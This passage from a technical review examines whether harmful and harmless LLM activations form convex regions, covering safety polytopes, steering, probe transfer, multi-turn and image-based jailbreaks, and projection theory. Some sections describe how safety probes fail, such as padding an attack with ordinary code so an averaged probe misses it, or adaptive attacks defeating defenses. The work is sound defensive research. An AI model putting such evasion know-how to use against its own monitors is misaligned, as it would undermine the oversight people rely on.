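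In practice, the method only approximates this solution. Tran and colleagues use 100 steps of gradient descent to minimise the sum of the distance and a penalty for violations. Because the penalty only discourages violations, the new activation may still be outside the polytope. The search also takes about 190 milliseconds for each token that needs steering. On one set of attacks, it raised the total time for generating replies from 35 to 102 seconds.

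### Attacks the polytope had and had not seen

Chen and colleagues tested the method on HarmBench, a collection of harmful behaviours and attacks meant to elicit them. Tran and colleagues fitted the polytope on 320 of the 400 behaviours and tested it on the other 80. They also tried an adaptive attack, which adjusts its prompts to the defended model. The table gives attack success rates without and with the polytope.

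| Model | Chen and colleagues | Tran and colleagues, unseen behaviours | Tran and colleagues, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2 7B | 12.92% → 0.26% | 6.06% → 6.88% | 72% → 76% |
| Ministral 8B | 55.77% → 3.25% | 51.19% → 23.91% | 74% → 70% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 27.57% → 11.81% | 23.89% → 5.35% | 62% → 63% |
| Gemma 2 9B | – | 19.50% → 8.00% | 70% → 67% |

In the original test, one attack accounts for almost all of Qwen2's remaining 11.81%. It succeeded every time, with or without the polytope.

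The rerun had weaker results for Llama2 and Ministral. Tran and colleagues attribute such differences to the stricter split between training and test data, since some earlier tests included behaviours that also appeared in training. They had a rival method to promote, but they used the settings that Chen and colleagues released for these models. Llama2 may have had too little to learn from, because it rarely complied with the attacks and under 4% of its training examples were unsafe. The adaptive attack was about as successful with the polytope as without it.

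Steering changed scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by less than 0.3 points in all four models. Qwen2's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 24.9% to 12.6%, but three other steering methods lowered it to about the same level, so the test setup may be the cause.

### What the accuracy figures can show

A polytope can block attacks without matching the true boundary, for example by being too small. Its accuracy as a classifier is a better measure of fit. On Llama2's activations, the polytope was 91.2% accurate, while a plain neural network was 97.3% accurate.

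Extra facets helped only a little. Chen and colleagues write that going from 1 facet to 40 raised Ministral's accuracy from 76.8% to 82.5%, although the averages in their detailed results range only from 82.9% to 83.6%. In another comparison on Ministral, using all the data together, one facet reached 80.2%, the polytope 82.2% and the neural network 83.9%. By any of these counts, a single flat boundary in feature space accounts for most of the accuracy, and the features contain little sign of a many-sided safe region.

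The neural network's lead does not show that the safe region is non-convex, because both classifiers can represent non-convex regions in activation space. Even one facet on top of a layer of ReLU features is a small neural network, and with enough features it can approximate almost any boundary in that space. The gap may come from the training objective or from the penalty that keeps most features at zero.

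*On the complexity of PAC learning in Hilbert spaces* (2023) states that any classification problem can be solved with a polytope after a suitable nonlinear map. But a classifier built on such a map may give little insight into the geometry of the original space, according to *Polyceptron* (2011), which fits polytopes directly to the data.

### One neuron, two neurons

The safe region in activation space is always convex when the encoder has only one ReLU neuron. The feature z = ReLU(w · h + b) never decreases as w · h increases, so a limit on z is a limit on w · h. The safe activations therefore form a half-space, unless every activation satisfies the limit or none does.

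With only two neurons, the safe region can be convex in feature space but not in activation space. Take the earlier example of a single number h with the features z₁ = ReLU(h) and z₂ = ReLU(−h), and suppose the only facet requires z₁ + z₂ ≥ 1. The safe region is a half-plane in feature space, but in activation space it is h ≤ −1 or h ≥ 1, which is disconnected. The activations −2 and 2 are safe, but their midpoint, 0, is not. The midpoint of their feature vectors, (1, 1), satisfies the constraint, but no activation produces it because the two neurons are never active together. Steering from 0 is also ambiguous because the nearest safe points, −1 and 1, are equally close.

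If every facet has only non-negative weights, the safe region is convex in activation space too. This is because the value of a ReLU feature at the midpoint of two activations is at most the average of its values at the two ends, and the same is true of any sum of such features with non-negative weights. The midpoint of two safe activations therefore satisfies every limit. The region can be non-convex only if some feature has a negative weight, meaning that more of that feature makes an activation safer. The facet in the example has two such features. Exceptions to rules can also produce negative weights. For example, a feature for a doctor's credentials would need one. Checking the signs in a fitted polytope would be an easy test, but it could only confirm convexity, because mixed signs do not prove that the region is non-convex.

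### Removing the encoder

Without the encoder, the facets are half-spaces in activation space itself, so the safe region has to be convex there. When Chen and colleagues tried this on Ministral, the polytope gave no protection: 51.5% of attacks succeeded, compared with 47.9% for the undefended model on the same seven attacks.

The complete lack of effect without the encoder suggests that steering hardly moved Ministral's activations. The search takes a limited number of small steps, and settings that work with the encoder may be too weak without it. Another possible explanation is that Ministral's safe region is not convex in activation space and the encoder is needed to make it convex. However, even a badly fitting polytope should stop some attacks, because a single half-space usually detects many harmful prompts.

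Tran and colleagues found evidence that half-spaces on raw activations can work. Using Qwen2 1.5B and a different steering rule, they trained one half-space for each of 14 kinds of harm and compared them with small neural networks whose boundaries can curve. The undefended model gave harmful replies to 22.8% of the test prompts. The table gives the rates after steering for three ways of combining the 14 boundaries.

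| How the steering combines the boundaries | Half-spaces | Curved boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the two most violated | 12.4% | 10.6% |
| Enforces each one separately | 8.9% | 1.8% |
| Merges all into one smooth score | 2.9% | 0.9% |

The curved boundaries did better every time, which is some evidence against a convex safe region in activation space. But the choice of rule mattered at least as much as the shape. The merged score is

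B = −(1/κ) ln Σ exp(−κ b_k),

where b_k is the score for harm k, positive on the safe side, and κ was 0.01. If all 14 scores are exactly at their boundaries, B is −264 rather than 0. This rule therefore pushes activations far past the boundaries, where the exact shape matters less. A low rate of harmful replies also can't reveal whether such a strong push makes the model refuse harmless requests.

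### Two planes for each kind of harm

In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) asked how many facets a polytope needs. They fitted a separate polytope for each of the 14 harm categories in BeaverTails, a public dataset of harmful and harmless text, mainly using the last layer of Qwen3.5 9B. They replaced the encoder with a sparse autoencoder, then sorted each category's unsafe examples into clusters and started training with one facet facing each cluster.

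Two facets were best for 12 of the 14 categories, one category needed three, and one has no result. Accuracy with the sparse features ranged from 95% to 99%. In the much smaller Qwen2 1.5B, two facets were best for 10 categories, though accuracy was sometimes lower. For child abuse, two facets reached 83.3%, while five facets with random starting positions had reached 93.1%.

Uehara and colleagues see the low number of clusters as suggestive evidence for the linear representation hypothesis, but their method could not have selected fewer than two. They chose the number with the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster, so it is undefined for a single cluster. Their search with random starting positions also began at two. The result therefore does not show that two planes are better than one, and the single-facet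 results from Chen and colleagues suggest that one might do nearly as well.

Each facet's starting weights come from the average of a cluster's features, which is never negative because the features are ReLU outputs. By the sign rule, each safe region is therefore convex in activation space when training begins, but training may then turn some weights negative.

### Cones around the harmful examples

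Uehara and colleagues also tried replacing each facet with a cone. A cone has a tip a, an axis given by a unit vector u, and an opening angle α between the axis and its side. A feature vector z is unsafe if it lies inside any cone, that is, if

(z − a) · u − ‖z − a‖ cos α > 0.

When α is 90 degrees, the second term vanishes and the cone becomes a half-space, which gives the polytope again. Below 90 degrees, each cone is still convex. The first term is linear, and the length ‖z − a‖ at a midpoint is at most the average of the lengths at the two ends. The score at the midpoint is therefore at least the average of the scores at the ends, so it is positive if both of those are.

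The safe region is everything outside the cones, and it is no longer convex. For example, a single cone in the plane might have its tip at the origin, its axis pointing right and an angle of 45 degrees. The points (1, 2) and (1, −2) are both outside the cone and therefore safe, but their midpoint, (1, 0), is on the axis and therefore harmful. The harmful region is still convex in this example, but with several separate cones neither region is convex.

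Cones and polytopes were about equally accurate. With sparse features from Qwen3.5 9B, cones did better in five of the 12 categories that have figures for both shapes, polytopes did better in five, and they tied in two. The largest difference was 1.7 percentage points. When Uehara and colleagues trained one model on all categories at once, with 36 facets or cones, the cones reached 95.6% and the polytope 94.0%. They attribute the polytope's lower score to the lengths of its facets' weight vectors, which ranged from 4.9 to 17.3, whereas the cone method scales every axis to length one.

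Such similar scores do not show which side is convex, because accuracy depends only on where the test examples fall. The best setting for the cones gave angles of about 87 degrees, close to the 90 degrees of a half-space. Such a cone still leaves out almost all of the half-space around it, because in 16,384 dimensions nearly every random direction is within two degrees of a right angle to the axis. The two boundaries classify much of the space differently but make nearly the same number of errors, so the examples probably lie mostly where the two classifications match.

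The disagreement would affect steering. If an activation lies beyond the facet but outside the cone, the polytope classifies it as unsafe and the cone classifies it as safe, so only steering based on the polytope would change it. To find out which classification is right, researchers would need to collect requests whose activations fall in that region and have people judge the replies.

The existing tests were unlikely to find such requests, because the training and test examples both came from BeaverTails. Uehara and colleagues did not test jailbreaks or steer any model with the cones. They did try a polytope on a separate set of 482 prompts with Qwen2 1.5B. It raised the share of harmful prompts blocked from 82.4% to 84.1%, but lowered the share of helpful requests let through from 96.5% to 89.3%.

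## Whether the boundary holds across tasks, attack styles and conversations

Researchers fitted and tested most of the boundaries described so far on requests from the same collections. The same probes often do much worse on requests from other sources, requests that set other tasks, or requests late in a conversation. Only one of the three possible explanations for this failure concerns the shape of the harmful region, so the failure doesn't by itself show that the region is not convex.

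- **Pieces:** the new harmful requests lie in a separate part of the space with harmless requests in between, so no flat boundary fits the old and new data together.
- **A surface cue:** one flat boundary would fit both, but the probe settled on another, based on something like phrasing that happened to go with harm in its training data.
- **A changed meaning:** a position that went with harm in the old data goes with something else in the new data, perhaps because the earlier conversation altered how the model represents what follows.

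### The pooled-probe test

To test whether the earlier probe failed because the region is in separate pieces or because the probe learned a surface cue, researchers can train one linear probe on data pooled from every source and test it on held-out requests from each. If the new probe succeeds on every source, a single flat boundary fits them all, and the earlier probe failed because its training data did not determine that boundary. The table gives a small two-dimensional example of each explanation.

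| Explanation | First source: harmful, harmless | Second source: harmful, harmless | Pooled linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface cue | (4, 4), (0, 0) | (−1, 4), (5, 0) | Succeeds |
| Pieces | (4, 0), (0, 0) | (−4, 0), (0, 0) | Fails |
| Changed meaning | (0, 4), (0, 0) | (0, 0), (0, 4) | Fails |

In the first row, the horizontal axis (x) might measure how much a request sounds like a command, and the vertical axis (y) how much harm it would do. A difference-in-means probe fitted on the first source flags every request with x + y above 4. It misclassifies both requests from the second source, although the line y = 2 correctly separates the harmful requests from the harmless ones across both sources.

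A linear probe fails on both of the other rows. A curved boundary can separate the pieces, but no classifier can handle the third row, because each point has both labels. If the activation also encodes which source or context a request belongs to, that extra coordinate separates the points. A curved boundary then works but a flat one still fails, as with the poison-control rule that reverses for doctors.

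The test needs far more prompts than the space has dimensions, or the probe could separate even randomly labelled prompts. Each source should also contain both harmful and harmless requests, or the probe could separate them by source instead of by harmfulness. Even perfect separation would not show that the harmful requests fill a convex region.

### Probes trained on one source

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that probes can transfer poorly to new collections of harmful prompts. They used seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters and trained each probe on one collection of harmful prompts and one of everyday instructions, Alpaca. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections, but caught between 0% and 43% of the prompts in two unfamiliar harmful collections. Larger models did not help. With the same training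 data, a probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 caught 13% of one collection, compared with 29% for a probe on the 8-billion version.

Random guessing would catch about half, so these probes were systematically wrong. Wording probably explains part of this. Alpaca consists of instructions, while one of the two harmful training collections consists of questions. A probe that learned to tell questions from instructions would put harmful instructions on the harmless side. The probes trained on the collection of questions did worst, catching at most 15%.

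Wang and colleagues tested for such cues directly. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt but keep its grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o then reworded the harmless prompts, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming words, such as the one about killing a Python process. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases reached 84% to 100% accuracy on the original collections, so a probe could learn to classify the training data well from wording alone.

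This is strong evidence that these probes relied on surface cues, but much weaker evidence for Wang and colleagues' broader hypothesis that the representations themselves mainly capture shallow patterns. The training data never paired a harmful prompt with a harmless one of the same form, so training did not push the probes toward a better boundary, even if one existed.

### Seventeen sources together

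*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) comes closest to a large-scale pooled test. Fomin, who works at the security firm Zenity, combined 18 collections containing 105,000 prompts in total, then merged two of the collections for testing, which left 17 sources. About 47% of the prompts were labeled malicious, which includes harmful requests as well as attempts to hijack a model's instructions or extract hidden information.

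A linear probe on the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 on held-out prompts from its training sources. When Fomin left each source out of training in turn and tested on it, the AUROC fell to 0.912. Probes on three other models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, dropped by 8 to 16.5 points in the same test.

Each probe trained on about 84,000 prompts, too many for the high figure to be a by-product of the 4,096 dimensions. A hyperplane in that space can reproduce half of all random labellings for only about a tenth as many prompts. A bigger problem is that the probes may have learned to separate sources. Six sources contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, and a linear classifier could identify a prompt's source 89% of the time. If each source formed a tight cluster, a hyperplane could separate the malicious clusters from the harmless ones for almost any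 assignment of those labels to the 17 clusters.

The sources that mix both kinds of prompt are therefore more informative. Four of them came with official test sets.

| Source | Share malicious | Accuracy with the source in training | Accuracy with the source left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

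The two accuracy columns use different samples from each source, so small differences between them mean little. One flat boundary classified about 95% or more of the prompts correctly in three of the four sources, including two where a probe trained without that source did much worse. For those two, a badly placed boundary explains the probe's failure better than a region split into separate pieces. The deepset result is harder to interpret because its test set has only 116 prompts.

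The probe may still be relying on incidental cues. Harmful and harmless prompts from the same source can differ in ways unrelated to harm, like the full stops that Llorente-Saguer had to remove, and a probe with thousands of weights can learn a separate cue for each source. It could then separate the classes linearly without detecting harmfulness. The remaining errors of 2% to 6% could also come from small pockets of harmless prompts inside the harmful region.

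Fomin found that information about a prompt's source overlaps with information about harm. Removing the 16 directions that best predicted the source lowered average accuracy on unseen sources by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. But accuracy rose by 21 points for one source and fell by 34 for another. None of seven standard methods for making classifiers transfer better closed the gap.

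A small neural network had an AUROC of only 0.841 on unseen sources, so allowing a curved boundary did not fix the poor transfer. The region could still consist of several pieces, because even a flexible classifier cannot locate a piece that only an unseen source occupies.

### The same requests, read a few tokens later

Where researchers read the activation also affects whether harm directions from different sources line up. David and Fomin (2026, *Prompted to Discriminate*) computed a difference in means from eight of nine malicious sources and tested whether it separated the ninth from a shared pool of harmless prompts. The average AUROC was 0.93 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.96 in Qwen 3.5 9B, but 0.74 in Gemma 4 12B. In Gemma, the directions for individual sources had an average cosine similarity of 0.18, an angle of about 80 degrees.

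They then appended a short text to each request and read the activation at its end. Gemma's AUROC rose to about 0.93. When the text was an instruction to classify the request, the average cosine similarity between the directions rose to 0.90, an angle of about 26 degrees. The model and the requests had not changed, so the scatter of directions at the original position was not a fixed property of how Gemma represents harm. Part of the new alignment may come from the shared harmless pool, because any general difference between that pool and the malicious sources pushes all the directions the same way.

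Adding a request to sort the input into meaningless classes "A" and "B" improved a trained probe's ranking of prompts about as much as adding one that named the classes malicious and benign. At a strict threshold, naming the classes helped more than using the meaningless labels. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the Llama probe detected between 5% and 78% of malicious prompts from unseen sources without any added text, and between 31% and 94% with the request that named the classes. David and Fomin do not claim that their probe measures harmfulness itself.

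### Probes that monitor Gemini

Transfer matters most when a probe screens real traffic. Kramár and colleagues, whose work informed the probes that monitor Gemini, measured how often several detectors missed requests for help with cyberattacks. All the probes in the table were trained on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, and one was also trained on long prompts. The last row shows results for a language model that classifies each prompt.

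| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long-prompt attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| Attention probe that scores short windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
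| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

The linear probe's failure on long prompts follows from averaging. It scores a prompt of n tokens as

(1/n) Σ w · xⱼ + b,

where xⱼ is the activation at token j. Suppose each token of an attack contributes a score of 5, each token of ordinary code contributes −1, and the threshold is 0. An attack of 200 tokens scores 5 on its own. With 1,000 tokens of code around it, the average is exactly 0, and any more code hides it. Each added token moves the averaged activation further along a straight line from the attack towards the code until it crosses the boundary. The boundary itself has not moved, and the individual tokens of the attack could still be far on the harmful side.

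Kramár and colleagues fixed this in two ways. Their windowed probe takes the highest score from any stretch of ten tokens, so surrounding code can't dilute it. Adding long prompts to the training data also worked, but training took 22 times as much compute. The second result resembles a pooled test, since attention probes missed 88% of long-prompt attacks without such prompts in their training data and 1% with them. But attention probes pass activations through a small neural network, so their success is not evidence for a flat boundary.

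Every probe was trained on multi-turn attacks, so missing training data explains the multi-turn column less easily. A strict threshold may account for some of the misses, because Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks when they set it. A second classifier can check doubtful cases. Passing 8% of prompts from the windowed probe to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either detector alone, though with wide error bars. Anthropic's screening system has a similar two-stage design.

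### Over-refusals inside task clusters

Many requests combine a task with a piece of text, as in "translate the following sentence". A model may refuse a harmless task because the text sounds dangerous. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, studied such over-refusals in Llama 3.1 8B on five tasks: translation, sentiment analysis, decryption, answering questions from supplied documents, and rephrasing. They treated the first four as harmless whatever the text, but not rephrasing, which can itself produce something harmful. All 48 over-refusals came from translation and sentiment analysis.

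In the middle of the network, activations grouped mainly by task. The silhouette score, which has a maximum of 1, peaked at 0.45 for the separation between tasks and never exceeded 0.17 for the separation between refused and answered requests within a task. The over-refusals sat inside their own task's cluster, close to the requests the model had answered and apart from the refusals of harmful requests. Refusals of harmful requests largely shared one direction across tasks. The average over-refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with that shared direction, an angle of about 66 degrees.

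Maskey and colleagues then compared two ways of reducing over-refusals. One removes the shared refusal direction from every activation, and the other steers each task separately.

| | Before steering | Shared direction removed | Task-specific steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-refusals | 55% | 25% | 0% |
| Refusals of harmful requests | 65% | 20% | 30% |

Task-specific steering did better on both measures, but it still eliminated more than half of the model's refusals of harmful requests. Removing the shared direction reduced correct refusals more than mistaken ones. These figures come from a single run.

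The pattern was weaker on a larger set of twelve tasks, where the similarity between the two directions rose to 0.67 in Llama and was 0.90 in Gemma 3 4B. The best single direction captured 80% of the variation among Llama's harmful-refusal directions and 47% among its over-refusal directions, a gap of 33 points. The gap was only 4 points in Qwen 2.5 7B and 6 points in Gemma 3 4B. The evidence that over-refusals have their own geometry therefore comes mostly from Llama.

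Even in Llama, the refused region could still be in one piece despite the different directions for different tasks. Suppose a model refuses whenever x + y exceeds 4. Translation requests might lie at (2, 1) when answered and (4, 1) when refused, and sentiment requests at (1, 2) and (1, 4). The two over-refusal directions are at right angles, but the same flat boundary separates answered from refused requests in both tasks.

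A pooled probe could answer the question for these two tasks. Maskey and colleagues trained linear probes to tell over-refusals from answered requests, and accuracy peaked in the middle layers. But the answered requests included other tasks, so a probe that only detected translation and sentiment analysis would already do fairly well. Restricting the data to those two tasks would remove this shortcut.

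The labels also depend on a policy. Maskey and colleagues count refusing to translate a dangerous sentence as a mistake, but refusing to continue a dangerous passage as legitimate, because the continuation could add to the harm. Someone who thought translations can also spread harm would relabel some of the points, and the permissible region would change shape even though the activations stayed the same.

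### Images: a shared direction and a different threshold

When a probe fails in a new context, either the request's activation has crossed a boundary that still marks the same distinction, or the boundary now marks a different one. To determine which happened, researchers must specify the label the boundary is supposed to track. For example, if a harmful request crosses to the side where the model answers, the boundary still separates refused requests from answered ones, but it no longer separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

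This seems to happen when part of a request is an image. *MMALIGNER* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared harmful requests written entirely as text with versions that expressed the same intent through text and an image. Four open-weight models refused 30% to 82% of the text versions but 1% to 50% of the mixed versions. GPT-5.4-mini's refusal rate fell from 83% to 57%.

Zhang and colleagues found a refusal direction using only text requests. For 20 harmless requests of each type, they measured how far they had to push the activations along this direction before the model refused, and used the median as that type's threshold. As a check, they applied a push of the same size to harmless image requests in three directions. The model refused 68% to 92% of requests pushed along the refusal direction, 0% to 8% of those pushed in the opposite direction, and 0% to 18% of those pushed at right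 angles to it.

The direction that controls refusal for text therefore also works for images, but far fewer harmful image requests reach the threshold.

| Model | Harmful text requests past the threshold | Harmful image requests past the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 31.8% | 0.01% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 91.6% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 89.0% | 51.9% |

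Zhang and colleagues conclude that image requests slip past a boundary that is still intact. Yet they estimate a separate threshold for images, which suggests at first sight that the boundary has moved. The two statements are compatible, because each threshold measures a push from where harmless requests of that type start. If d is the refusal direction, μ the average harmless activation and τ the push, the boundary is at about

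c = μ · d + τ.

Harmless text requests might average 1 along d and need a push of 5 to reach the boundary, while harmless image requests might average 3 and need a push of 3, so the boundary is at 6 in both cases. If c differed between text and images, the boundary itself would have shifted.

Even a real shift in the threshold would not make the refused region non-convex. Let m be 0 for text and 1 for images, and suppose the model represents m as a direction. Refusing text when x · d exceeds τ₀ and images when it exceeds τ₁ amounts to the single rule

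x · d − (τ₁ − τ₀)m > τ₀,

which is still linear. The boundary is tilted, and a pooled linear probe could find it. Only a change in the direction itself would add a product of m and x to the rule and bend the boundary.

The thresholds are approximate. Qwen2.5-VL refused 82% of the harmful text requests, but 92% were past its threshold, so at least 10% were past the threshold and still answered. Used to detect harm, the same boundary would miss nearly every harmful image request in the two LLaVA models. When Zhang and colleagues trained models to move harmful image requests past the threshold, the average refusal rate rose to 99%. This is consistent with the points having moved, but other kinds of refusal training might also have raised the rate.

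### When a conversation reverses a direction

A conversation can do more than shift a threshold. Lampinen and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions and recorded the activation at each possible answer, "Yes" and "No". On questions asked without any earlier conversation, they fitted a linear probe φ that scored factual answers above false ones. They then asked other questions after various conversations and added up the margins

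φ(factual answer) − φ(false answer).

The probe's offset cancels in this subtraction, so a shifted threshold can't change the margin. A negative margin means the false answer now scores higher.

After a user announced "opposite day" and the model gave two examples of reversed answers, the margin became negative. A probe for ethical answers reversed in the same way. Lampinen and colleagues point out that a surface cue could explain both results. In ordinary conversation, the model is expected to give the factual or ethical answer, so a probe that tracked the expected answer would work there but reverse when a user asked for the opposite.

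For factuality, they then trained a pooled probe on questions asked both with and without the opposite-day instruction. Such a probe can work only if some direction tracks factual answers in both cases, and they found one. They did not repeat this step for ethics, so the reversal of the ethics direction may reflect only a surface cue.

The hardened factuality probe still reversed in two longer conversations, one in which the model discussed whether it was conscious and another in which it made increasingly extravagant claims about chakras (centres of spiritual energy in some Indian traditions). Margins mostly stayed positive on general science questions but became negative on questions about the topic under discussion. The model's own answers followed the same pattern. After the chakra conversation, its accuracy fell from 99% to 95% on general questions and from 78% to zero on chakra questions.

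The facts had not changed, so the side of the boundary that used to mean "factual" no longer did for these topics, though it still roughly matched what the model would say. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories on related themes had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the representations follow the role the model is playing, so an activation may cross a boundary that still indicates how the model will behave.

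Their steering experiment counts against this simpler reading in one case. With no earlier conversation, steering along a direction found just before the answer pushed the model towards "yes". After the chakra conversation, the same steering made "no" more likely, which can't happen if a fixed boundary has a fixed effect on behaviour. After the consciousness conversation, however, steering worked roughly as it did with no earlier conversation. The steering direction came from a different token position than the factuality direction, so the experiment does not show what the factuality direction itself does.

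None of these conversations involved harmful requests, and the only ethics test was opposite day. The effect may still matter for safety probes, because it grew with model size. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 changed little, while the versions with 12 and 27 billion parameters reversed. Evidence from small models could therefore make directions in large models seem more stable than they are.

### Attacks spread over several turns

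Some attacks split a harmful aim across several messages, most of which look innocent on their own. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) studied three automated methods of this kind on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They computed harmfulness directions from 100 pairs of harmful and harmless goals on matched topics, then tested the directions on 100 other goals.

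They found no reversal. The harmful and harmless conversations became easier to separate over successive turns, particularly in the middle and late layers. The separation was clearest when the model saw the full history, and generally weaker when it saw only the latest message or the whole conversation pasted into a single message. The signal therefore came partly from what had built up over the conversation.

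Husieva and Alvarez applied the same directions to early, middle and late turns, so the simplest interpretation is that the activations moved further to the harmful side of a boundary whose meaning stayed the same. The direction that separated successful from failed attacks was only weakly aligned with the harmfulness directions, so an attack could succeed while the model's representation of harm grew stronger. This is consistent with the finding that harmfulness and refusal are represented separately in single requests.

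The directions for different attack methods had low to moderate cosine similarities. Each direction usually worked best on the method it came from but was still useful on the others. The harmful region may consist of separate pieces, or each method's conversations may lie in a different place on the harmful side of one flat boundary. Training one probe on all three methods and testing it on held-out conversations from each would help to decide between these explanations.

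Surface cues may be a problem here too. For the multi-turn directions, the attack software generated both the harmful and the harmless conversations, but it ran attacks only for the harmful goals. The directions may therefore partly reflect an attack's style, not just its aim. Husieva and Alvarez also suggest that later messages state the harmful aim more openly, which would make them easier to detect without any change in how the model represents harm.

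Lampinen and colleagues read activations at the model's answers and asked whether those answers were true, while Husieva and Alvarez read them at the end of the user's messages and asked whether the goal was harmful. The attacks also did not involve asking the models to reverse their answers. The two studies therefore do not contradict each other, but no one has yet shown that a harmfulness direction still separates harmful goals from harmless ones under the kind of role-play that reversed the factuality direction.

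A monitor with a fixed threshold may still fail even if harmful and harmless conversations become better separated over the turns. AUROC depends only on how conversations rank against each other at the same stage. If all scores rise as conversations get longer, a threshold set on single requests will flag more and more harmless conversations, even while the ranking improves.

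## What nonconvexity does to projection and erasure

Besides monitoring activations, developers can change them by projection or erasure. Projection moves an activation to the nearest point in a set that developers consider safe, while erasure is meant to remove all information about a concept. Both can fail when regions are not convex, but for different reasons, so an arrangement of requests that makes one fail may not affect the other.

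### Three ways to move an activation

The simplest operation, already familiar from steering, removes the component along a unit direction r:

x ← x − (x · r)r.

A gentler one clamps the component at a threshold. It leaves an activation alone if its score is high enough, and otherwise raises the score to the threshold. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, call their version activation capping:

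h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0),

where v is a unit vector and τ is the threshold. Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 3. The activation (3, 3) scores 4.2, so the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. The activation (1, 1) scores 1.4, so it moves by 1.6v to (1.96, 2.28), which scores exactly 3.

The most general operation moves an activation to the nearest point of a chosen set S:

P(x) = the point s in S with the smallest ‖x − s‖.

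Removing a direction and clamping are special cases of it.

| Operation | Set it treats as safe | Activations it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a direction | The hyperplane x · r = 0 | Nearly all, including those of harmless requests |
| Clamp at a threshold | The half-space h · v ≥ τ | Those that score below τ |
| Move to the nearest point | Any set S | Those outside S |

Hyperplanes and half-spaces are always convex, so the first two operations are mathematically well behaved even if permissible requests fill a quite different region. Designers can draw the region more accurately with the third, but they must then check whether it is convex.

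### Why the permissible region has to be convex

If S is closed, meaning that it includes its boundary, every activation x has at least one nearest point in S. If S is also convex, there is only one. Suppose that p and q were two nearest points, both at distance D. Their midpoint m would also be in S, and

‖x − m‖² = D² − ¼‖p − q‖²,

so m would be closer to x than either of them, which is a contradiction.

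Projection onto a closed convex set also never moves two activations further apart. Let p be the nearest point to x, and q the nearest point to y. Seen from p, the directions to x and to any other point of S form an angle of at least 90 degrees. Otherwise a short step from p towards that other point, which convexity keeps inside S, would get closer to x. The same is true at q, so

(x − p) · (q − p) ≤ 0 and (y − q) · (p − q) ≤ 0.

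Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives

‖p − q‖² ≤ (p − q) · (x − y) ≤ ‖p − q‖ ‖x − y‖,

and therefore ‖p − q‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖. Two similar requests stay similar after the projection, at least at that layer. Later layers are nonlinear and can still magnify a small difference.

According to *A Note on The Convexity of Chebyshev Sets*, in three or more dimensions this guarantee holds for all closed convex sets only if the distance comes from an inner product, as Euclidean distance does. The Safety Polytope minimises city-block distance, so it has no such guarantee.

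Convexity is also necessary for every point in the space to have exactly one nearest point in the set. A set with this property is called a Chebyshev set. *Chebyshev Sets, Klee Sets, and Chebyshev Centers with respect to Bregman Distances* (2010) recounts that Bunt and Motzkin independently proved in the mid-1930s that every Chebyshev set in finite-dimensional Euclidean space is convex. Deka has since given a new proof. The result does not extend to all infinite-dimensional spaces, since *Chebyshev Sets* (Fletcher and Moors, 2014) constructs a nonconvex Chebyshev set in one. Language model representation spaces are finite-dimensional, so the theorem applies to them.

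Projection moves harmful activations into the permissible region, so the permissible region is the one that has to be convex. If the harmful region is convex and has a curved boundary, the permissible region around it is not convex, and some harmful activations have no unique nearest permissible point. Finding that harmful requests fill a convex region would therefore be a problem for projection, unless the boundary were flat.

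### A harmful disc

Suppose harm is the inside of a disc of radius 1 around the origin, and everything else is permissible. The nearest permissible point to a harmful activation x is x/‖x‖, straight out from the centre. Activations at (0.01, 0) and (−0.01, 0), which are 0.02 apart, move to (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which are 2 apart. At the centre, every point on the circle is equally near.

Exact ties are rare, because points with more than one nearest point fill no volume. The practical problem is that projection is unstable near them. In the disc, projection stretches small sideways gaps between points by a factor of 1/ρ at distance ρ from the centre, which is 2 halfway out and about 1.1 at a distance of 0.9. This has little effect on requests near the boundary but a large effect on those deep inside the harmful region, which a safeguard most needs to handle predictably.

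A different rule for choosing the destination can't repair this, because any rule that leaves permissible activations alone and sends every activation in the disc to a permissible point must jump somewhere. This follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which Warglien and Gärdenfors used in their argument about communication. Suppose such a rule had no jumps. Applying it to the disc, rescaling each result to length 1, and then reversing its sign would give a continuous map from the disc to itself. This map would send every point to the edge, and each point on the edge to the opposite side, so no point would stay where it was. Brouwer's theorem rules out such a map.

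### An exception at the corner

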